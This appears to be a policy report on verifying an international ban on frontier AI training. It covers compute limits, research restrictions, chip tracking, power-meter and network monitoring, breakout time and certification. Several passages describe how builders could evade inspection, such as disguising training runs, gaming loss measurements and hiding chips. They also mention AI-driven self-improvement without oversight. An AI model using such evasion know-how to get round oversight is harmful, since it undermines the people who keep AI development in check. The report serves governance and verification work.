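The draft concedes that its plan has serious costs. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the powers to centralise chips and track researchers, although the draft argues that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

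A compute limit also catches harmless projects, because it applies regardless of what the computation is for. The draft lets the inspectorate make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A developer could abuse any of these exceptions by mislabeling a forbidden project, so inspectors would still need to see what an exempt project is training.

### How a fixed limit loosens

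Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C FLOP today will take C/r^t after t years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of r = 3 from earlier research. What takes 10^24 FLOP now will then take 10^22 when 3^t = 100, which gives

t = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

A developer could then train a model as capable as one from today's prohibited run by using 16 H100s for a week, which nobody has to report. The upper limit would become less strict much sooner. A model as capable as gpt-oss-120B, which took five times the permitted compute, would fit under the limit after about a year and a half.

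The chip limit has the same problem. To keep restricting the same AI abilities, it would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and after that it would start to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The threefold rate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The rate may be higher for the leading developers, whose best methods are secret.

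| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 | Time until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (from Patel and Han) | 7.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold (hypothetical) | 2 years | 1.2 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

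Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest a recent jump in how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower is better. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

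This does not mean that the compute needed for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast. Loss improves when developers use more compute as well as when they use it better. Only better methods weaken a compute limit, because they let developers achieve more within it, while a bigger training run would violate it. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need to know how much compute went into each model.

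A less dramatic explanation for the change is also possible. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The faster fall began around the time of a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have made further quick gains by using spare computing power. The shape of the curve may also be a measurement artefact, a concern of the philosopher Toby Ord that Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

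If gw is right, the long-run rate could still be about threefold a year. But if two years of that progress came at once, the result would be a ninefold drop, which would badly surprise a treaty body that reviews its limits once a year. The slow years before 2026 aren't reassuring either. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. The new data are therefore a reason to prepare for rates above threefold, though they aren't enough to set a new rate for the formula.

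### A limit on measured abilities

A limit on abilities would not loosen in this way, because a model that shows a forbidden ability in testing breaks the rule however little compute it took to train. The main problem is that inspectors can test a model only once it exists, and by then somebody can copy it. The draft agreement reduces this problem for the training runs it monitors by letting inspectors demand checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and order a pause if the abilities look worrying. Inspectors could not do this for a secret project.

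Pretraining loss might give an earlier warning, because developers can use it to forecast how capable a model will be. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

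*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes someone who expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At the earlier rate of progress, loss would have taken four and a half years to fall from 0.8 to 0.70. At the recent rate it would take about eight months, so negotiators would have to settle on a number quickly.

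Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. Lorica explains that a cap on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

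Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their loss per token, so an unadjusted comparison would place Anthropic closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

Cheating may be a bigger problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thinks a developer could easily worsen its measured loss while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset on purpose. Inspectors could make this harder by running the test themselves on text the developer has never seen.

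Tests of a model's abilities would work better alongside a compute limit than in place of one. They can show that a permitted training run should stop, or that the compute limit has become too loose. But they can do little to deter a builder who never submits a model for testing.

### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose systems, techniques for training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. The treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it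 did not advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on AI research "normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary because developers could keep improving AI through better methods if a treaty limited only compute. Even an imperfect research ban would help. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year instead of 3, it would take 8.4 years to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, twice as long as without the ban.

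Counting chips would not be enough to enforce such a ban. Patel and Han's training runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the draft's reporting threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 could finish a run of that size in less than three hours.

The draft relies instead on monitoring people. By its estimate, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft also requires reported training runs to use only techniques from an approved list. If inspectors find an unfamiliar method in one of these runs, they have evidence that somebody did forbidden research.

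The most serious objection for deterrence is that the boundary between permitted and forbidden work is unclear. A developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^24 FLOP, but a mathematician may not know whether a new result will "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. If honest researchers cannot tell what is allowed, they cannot trust the promise that those who comply will be left alone. To address this, the draft would create an office to answer questions about the boundary.

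The restrictions also have to be broad. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data saved more compute than better model designs, though they note that data improvements might matter less for larger models. A ban on new algorithms alone could therefore miss the larger source of progress. Scher and colleagues include data selection and generation in their definition of the methods behind frontier models. But companies filter text for many ordinary purposes, and inspectors would struggle to tell which projects could advance frontier models.

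Free speech is another obstacle. Under a 1946 law, the United States treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts never settled whether this rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. A ban on AI research would raise the same constitutional question for a much larger field.

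Secret research might escape detection. The draft acknowledges that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. If a government hid and protected such a team, p could be close to zero.

A research ban could still slow a secret project. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would probably stop much of the open research that the project would otherwise copy. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting funding and publication. They could also give priority to restricting techniques for training outside monitored sites, because the purpose of that research is easier to recognise and it directly threatens inspections.

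### AI systems that develop their successors

Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Kaplan argues that developers must not let this happen without human oversight. A ban could prohibit it directly by forbidding developers to hand AI research over to AI.

A ban on using AI models for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence, would be very hard for inspectors to check. According to Scher and colleagues, it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing such work. A data centre running models that do this research could look much like one running models that answer customers' questions. A limit on training compute does not cover this work, because running a model is not training it.

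In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much in this way. That assumption is now much weaker. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's recent models have produced results on open mathematical problems, and Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, partly discovered by AI, could begin as early as 2027.

A ban on all AI assistance would apply to nearly every developer. By 2025 some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. The rule would have to distinguish assistance from control. For example, it could require a named person to approve the design, start and release of every training run above the reporting threshold, and to keep records for inspectors. Inspectors could confirm somebody signed, but could not easily tell whether that person understood the plan. Somebody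 who approves hundreds of AI-written experiments a day might satisfy the rule without controlling the work.

Lorica suggests paying closer attention to how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI. A treaty body could collect that figure from developers, but the figure would be a poor trigger for penalties until they agreed on how to measure it. A conduct rule could be a condition for approving a training run at a declared site. It would offer little protection against a secret project unless an insider reported the project.

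### Changing the limit without making it unclear

Of these options, the compute limit gives builders the clearest warning, but its numbers will need regular revision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement from If Anyone Builds It, says its figures should be treated "only as guesses".

Both versions let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. To keep a change longer, the earlier version requires a majority vote in a 15-member council. The later one gives the United States and China a veto each, so a stricter limit expires if either objects. Because algorithms continue to improve, the ban gradually weakens during a deadlock.

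Members could put a schedule in the treaty that lowers the limit every January, for example threefold, unless they agree otherwise. The limit would go from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. If members deadlocked, it would keep falling, and developers would know the limit years in advance. After five years, however, it would be about 4 × 10^21, which is below the draft's original reporting threshold and would affect many small developers. A schedule can delay dangerous systems, but if research continues at full speed, the limit eventually has to fall far enough to restrict ordinary computing.

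Emergency changes would still be necessary after a sudden advance. To keep them fair, the body should publish the new limit and the date it takes effect, and apply it only from then on. It could pause a training run that inspectors had already approved, but should not punish the developer for starting it. The body may have to keep its reasons secret, because explaining the cut could reveal to rivals which new method had prompted it.

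The rules for counting operations need as much care as the limit itself. The draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers cannot shrink the total by choosing a different number format. A treaty should also add together successive training runs on the same model, because otherwise a developer could do ten runs that each stay just under the limit.

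The body could give binding rulings in advance on borderline projects. A developer who described a project accurately and received approval would be safe from penalties, even if the body later banned similar projects. A developer who went ahead without asking could not later claim that the limit was unclear. States that threaten sabotage instead, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would need an equally clear trigger, but they would have no neutral office to rule on borderline cases.

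## Finding a forbidden project in time

Deterrence depends heavily on p, the chance of detecting a forbidden project in time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that operators used their chips as reported, that those uses were legal, that those chips did no unreported work, and that nobody is hiding a large stock of other chips.

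A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will probably choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, p is about 0.3, and better checks on the reports will not raise it.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could cover all four checks, so each layer is a backup for the others. The scheme uses satellite images and searches for hidden sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

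*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed many of the same methods and estimated how long each would take to introduce, assuming strong political support. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. The lead times below come from these three studies.

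| Method | What it can show | Lead time | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | How many chips exist and who should have them | Under 1 year | The size and location of each owner's stock |
| Counting chips on site | Whether registered chips are still there | Under 1 year | The layout of the data centre |
| Jointly monitored gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years | Deliveries and removals |
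| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Under 1 year | Only what is visible from above |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard chips are working, and perhaps at what | Needs more research | Patterns of activity |
| Repeating reported work | Whether the work happened as reported | Needs more research | Code and model weights, unless the test site is secure |
| Network recorders | What data the chips exchange | Needs more research | Possibly code, data and weights |
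| Location checks by signal | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | Approximate location |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | Depends on the design |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Almost none | Whatever staff disclose |
| National intelligence | Any breach | Already in use | Sources and methods, if agencies share their evidence |

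### Keeping track of the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because they come from few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production.

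Chips already sold are a much bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably identify many of these owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

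Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced just 15 percent of the chips to specific data centres, though it searched only for the largest ones. A treaty could require owners to report where the rest are, and inspectors could then check the reports.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If a data centre reports 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, checking 300 random serial numbers gives a 95 percent chance of finding a discrepancy. If only 16 are missing, the same chance requires about 17,000 checks. Inspectors could therefore easily detect that a large cluster was missing from a declared site, but not a few servers.

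Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Rahman argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that training this way is less efficient and takes more chips, so a register that covers most chips makes it difficult.

### Searching for hidden sites

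A register does not cover chips that were never entered in it, so inspectors also have to search for unregistered data centres. The largest ones are visible from space. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four below that size. A site with 100 chips has no distinctive external features. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

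Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less when they are closed, so a steady load of this size stands out. Utilities have found similar hidden loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering each area with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

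Power records alone cannot directly reveal chips that share a meter with a much larger business, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites are big enough to mask 16 chips. If k of these sites contain part of a banned project and inspectors visit a random fraction f of them all, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

A larger project needs more sites, which makes it easier to find. The first three rows below are Parshall's estimates for a project that uses 16-chip sites, and the last applies the same method to the 10^24 limit in the draft agreement.

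| Size of the banned run | Visits a year for a 95 percent chance of detection within two years |
|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 91,000 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Random visits could plausibly find a 10^26 FLOP run, but not one just above the draft's limit. These figures also assume that inspectors never miss chips at a site they visit. Allowing for small clusters inside very large businesses raises the number of visits needed to find a 10^26 FLOP run to 6,748.

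Inspectors may not need a 95 percent chance of detection. In Parshall's version of the deterrence inequality, which matches the case where the penalty ends the project and q is 1, p has to exceed G/(G + S). If the penalty is three times the gain, p only has to exceed 0.25, and about 260 visits a year would be enough for the 10^26 run. Doubts about whether members would punish a breach raise the required p.

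Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust grid measurements. That is reasonable when a cooperating government is looking for a company's secret project. But a government that is hiding its own project also controls the utilities, so foreign inspectors would have to install their own meters or rely on other evidence.

### Checking what the known chips are doing

An inspector who finds every registered chip in place still does not know how the chips were used before the visit. One answer is to station inspectors on site permanently. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, with access to the hardware and the right to question employees.

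Operators will want to know who these inspectors work for. In a Uppsala University dataset of treaty inspections (2026), 95 percent of treaties between two countries have each side inspect the other. This suits governments that trust only their own experts, but it also lets a rival's inspectors into the facility. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that countries without leading AI companies, such as Australia, would make better verifiers because they have no such companies to favour and no advanced AI programme that could use a rival's secrets.

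Inspectors could audit computing time as accountants audit money. The operator would report how it used its chips, and the inspectors would check whether any time was missing. If an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in use, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use nearly a tenth of them. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would use less than 1 percent.

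Baker and colleagues expect measurements from sensors outside the chips to have a margin of error, and think such sensors suit rules under which a small amount of unreported computing does little harm. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the 100,000-chip site for almost the whole month, so even rough accounts should reveal it. A run of 10^24 FLOP could fall within the margin of error.

To test the operator's reports, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the reported work and compare the results. If a tenth of the pieces are false, checking 29 gives a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false piece. But inspectors would need code and model weights to repeat the work, and these may be among a country's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating it in a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that building one would be hard. Baker and colleagues also warn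 that an operator might be able to fake results that pass the test.

Power meters expose much less. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a meter that checked every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day at a site where no training was taking place.

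Watching for a whole day worked better. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising a run, and the meter still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise, with false alarms in 0.1 percent of cases. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 percent, so a three-day run would take about six to eleven days, giving inspectors more time.

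These results come from simulated power data, so the next step is to test the meters in working data centres, as the Lowy Institute recommends. A meter also responds to any work with a similar pattern of power use, and its readings can distinguish a legal training run from an illegal one only by the run's size. Meters would be most useful at sites whose operators say they do no training.

A recorder on the network cables would show more, because inspectors could check whether the data passing between chips fits the work the operator reported. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this approach but does not address undeclared chips. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest recorders would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips.

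Inspectors could limit the traffic between chips instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart consider this method one of the best options if a treaty comes soon. It suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one, because a single group of 128 chips could complete 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

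### Mechanisms inside the chips

A chip could in principle record its own activity. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari notes that their designers built them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough, so a government that wants a ban next year cannot count on them.

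Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually give the most precise evidence, but they describe the security problems as severe and unsolved. Inspectors may not trust the company or country that made the chip, and they usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A cheaper alternative is to seal existing chips in a box with a separate security processor, which would monitor what the chips run and disable them if somebody broke into the box. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Inspectors would still need physical access to every chip, so they could not use the boxes on chips they had not found.

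Chips could also confirm their location by answering signals from servers at known positions. If an answer comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and anybody who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand a major government's attempt to extract the key.

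### People who would have to keep the secret

A large AI project needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three model families and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a breach, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Suppose each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting a banned project, independently of the others. With 287 insiders, the chance that at least one reports it is 94 percent, but with 20 it is only 18 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, since a government would choose loyal people, watch them and threaten them all in the same way. AI systems may also take over more of the work, leaving fewer people who know about the project.

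A good whistleblower programme would make reporting easier. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has told the inspectors, so that they can recognise a lie. Employees could also meet inspectors regularly, which would make it harder for a government to keep the two apart, and could be rewarded for accurate reports. Interviews might reveal a breach that nobody meant to disclose, because a group of people would have to keep to the same false story. To protect other secrets, the two sides could agree in advance on a narrow set of questions.

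These methods need no new technology, so they could start before any of the devices are ready. They also make the devices harder to defeat, because tampering with chips or meters requires people who might reveal it.

National intelligence agencies can look for a project without the suspect's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing an informant or an intercepted message, and other member countries may suspect it of inventing the charge. An AI inspectorate could use such tips to decide where to look, then try to confirm them with evidence it can publish.

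### How long a banned run takes

A run of C FLOP on N H100s, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second each, takes

T = C / (4 × 10^14 × N) seconds.

The formula assumes that the chips run without interruption and lose no time coordinating, so it underestimates the time for large or scattered clusters. But it also assumes a lower chip speed than the draft agreement does, so it gives five years rather than two for 16 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the draft's speed, every time below would be about 2.5 times shorter.

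The table compares the length of a 10^24 run with random inspections that average one a month, one a week or one a day.

| Chips | Length of the run | Chance of a visit during the run: monthly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 62% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9% | 34% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1% | 4% | 25% |

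Even weekly visits to a large data centre would usually miss the run while it was happening. Continuous metering and record-keeping are far more useful there because they let inspectors discover the breach afterwards. The draft's limit is so low that late discovery may still be soon enough.

These visits would not find chips at a site the inspectors do not know about. A register that covered 99.9 percent of the world's 20.2 million chips would still miss about 20,000, and a builder who had all of them could complete a 10^24 run in a day and a half. With 1,000 chips, or 0.005 percent of the total, the same run would take a month.

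To see how many missing chips a ban could tolerate, suppose that real danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that members want a full year to find and stop a secret project. The hidden chips must then number fewer than

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 7,900,

where 3.15 × 10^7 is the number of seconds in a year. Halving the number of hidden chips doubles the time available, but doubling the visits to declared sites does not change it at all. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold every year, the tolerable number falls to about 2,600 after one year and 880 after two. A ban therefore has to find the remaining chips faster than progress makes them more useful.

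Nobody has measured p for an AI ban, so the values below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They assume a ban with a good register, on-site inspectors and a whistleblower programme. The last column uses the deterrence inequality with q = 0.5 and a penalty that ends the project.

| Secret project | Rough value of p | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| A company's large training run, under a cooperating government | 0.9 | 1.2 |
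| A state's hidden site with 10,000 chips | 0.5 | 3 |
| A state's hidden site with 1,000 chips | 0.15 | 12 |

The value for the smallest site could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two. It depends mostly on whether an insider talks or an intelligence agency gets lucky, and an inspectorate can't guarantee either.

### Open breaches and breakout time

If a state breaks the rules openly by expelling the inspectors, everyone will know within hours. Other members then have to respond before the breakout time runs out, which is the time between the state's decision to break the rules and its possession of the forbidden system.

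A state that pursues a forbidden project openly can use every chip in the country, not just those it has hidden. With a million H100s, it could in theory complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.9 days. The IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a diversion of plutonium would be ten times too slow, and a council that needed a week to meet would convene after the run had finished. The state might also do its planning and testing before it expelled anybody, leaving only the final run for afterward.

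The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage fears that AI breakout times could be shorter, because some specific but important changes could take hours, minutes or even seconds. For example, a company might switch off a safety feature that was slowing its efforts to automate AI research. Brundage is not certain of this, and allows that the most dangerous activities may take months.

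The shortest of these times apply to changes in how people use a model they already have. A new training run on a realistic number of chips takes days or months, so a ban on training dangerous models gives more warning than one that allows them under safety conditions. But if a permitted model could help build a banned one, there could be little warning even under a strict limit on training.

Brundage expects that inspectors could keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, each a multi-billion-dollar investment, but that the top 100 would be much harder to track and the top 1,000 harder still.

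### Gaining more time

Continuous monitoring shortens the delay between a breach and the alarm. If a 10,000-chip site starts a banned run that takes 2.9 days and its meters trigger an alarm within an hour, almost the whole run remains. Continuous monitoring would produce more data than human inspectors could study, so Brundage suggests that trusted AI auditors might do it, though nobody knows yet how well this would work. Once a state expels the inspectors, the other members can learn from monitoring only that it has stopped.

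Joint custody of chips would make it harder for a country to benefit from expelling inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into a few facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely while several countries monitored the entrances. The American and Soviet arms treaties set a precedent for jointly monitored entrances. If the facility were in a third country, the chips' owner could not seize them just by ordering the inspectors to leave.

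Chips kept in their own country could run on licences that expire unless an international body renews them, an approach Scher and Thiergart also discuss. If the country expelled the inspectors, its chips would then eventually shut down. The run by the state with a million H100s takes only 2.9 days, so a monthly licence would be useless, but a daily one would stop the run about a third of the way through. The body would also gain the power to switch off a country's AI services in an unrelated dispute, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. The licensing mechanism would also have to resist tampering by a government that physically holds the chips, which current hardware probably cannot do.

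The bluntest option is to have fewer chips. *Article VII*, part of If Anyone Builds It's commentary on the earlier draft treaty, notes that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time as long as algorithms did not improve. Removing 90 percent of the million chips would lengthen the run from 2.9 days to 29, and removing 99 percent would lengthen it to 290. Few governments would accept the loss of so many useful services, and the benefit would not last. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would cancel out a tenfold reduction in chips in about two years.

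Members could instead write the warning time they want into the treaty. A forum post, *AI breakout time*, proposes setting the compute limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would always need some minimum time to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. The limit would fall whenever the time needed dropped below that minimum. This targets the right quantity, but the treaty body would have to estimate how long it would take to build a system that nobody has built, and a state could reasonably dispute the estimate.

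Rules for leaving the treaty can also provide warning. The earlier draft treaty requires a year's notice (If Anyone Builds It, *Article XV*), during which the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build the banned systems after it leaves. A state planning a breakout would presumably ignore this rule, but expelling inspectors without notice would be an obvious breach, and it would happen before any chips began running.

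## Auditing and certifying the systems that are allowed

Even a strict ban would leave most AI development legal. Developers would still train models below the limit and run older ones, and other countries would want to know which of these systems were safe to buy. A treaty body could tell them by auditing developers and certifying those that meet its standard.

A certificate can deter breaches if people refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to an uncertified developer, and hospitals and banks could refuse to buy its models. If a government failed to enforce the rules, its whole country could lose export markets.

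In the deterrence inequality, exclusion reduces the gain from a breach (G), because a model that few customers are allowed to buy earns little. It can also raise q, because an uncertified developer stays excluded until it shows that it complies, and members do not have to agree on new sanctions.

The size of the threat depends on which countries take part. Suppose an AI company earns 100 a year worldwide and would have to spend 15 to comply. It does better by staying out if members buy 10 percent of its output, but much better by complying if they buy 40 percent. A scheme that begins with the largest buyers could therefore attract others, while one that begins with small countries might never grow.

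### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most developed version of this idea comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each government to deal with its own companies. It would work in these steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
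2. Each state puts the standards into its own law, licenses its AI developers and makes them liable for harm.
3. The organisation checks whether the state's oversight meets the standards, and certifies the state if it does.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified states.
5. They can also stop selling uncertified states specialised chips and other things needed to build AI.

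Trager and colleagues add that a state might have to apply these trade restrictions to earn its own certificate. A government that kept buying from an uncertified state would then risk losing access to other members' markets. This would raise q by giving members a selfish reason to enforce the rules.

The proposal is for a general system of regulation, but it could be used to impose a ban. The standards could require every state to refuse licences for training runs above the limit and to prosecute anyone who trains without a licence.

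Certifying countries has practical advantages. The organisation would assess fewer than 200 governments instead of thousands of companies. National regulators can also search offices and arrest people, which an international auditor cannot do. Customs officers could check which country a product came from instead of examining the model behind it.

That last advantage shrinks when supply chains cross borders. A certified country might export a car whose designers used an AI service from an uncertified country, and inspectors couldn't tell by examining the car. Importers would have to collect declarations from their suppliers, and some suppliers would lie. Software is even harder to check, because customers can download a model without it passing through customs.

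The penalty may also be too large to use. So many companies now use AI that a ban on goods embodying it could stop most trade with the uncertified country. Members would hesitate to do that over one badly supervised developer, and the country's honest developers would lose their markets despite having done nothing wrong. A treaty could reduce both problems by imposing penalties in steps, for example a warning, then a ban on AI services, and only later a ban on goods.

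### What happened in aviation

*International Governance of Civilian AI* borrows from organisations in aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited governments' oversight of air safety since 1999. In recent years the average country has had just under 70 percent of the required measures in place. ICAO publishes its results but cannot stop an unsafe airline from flying.

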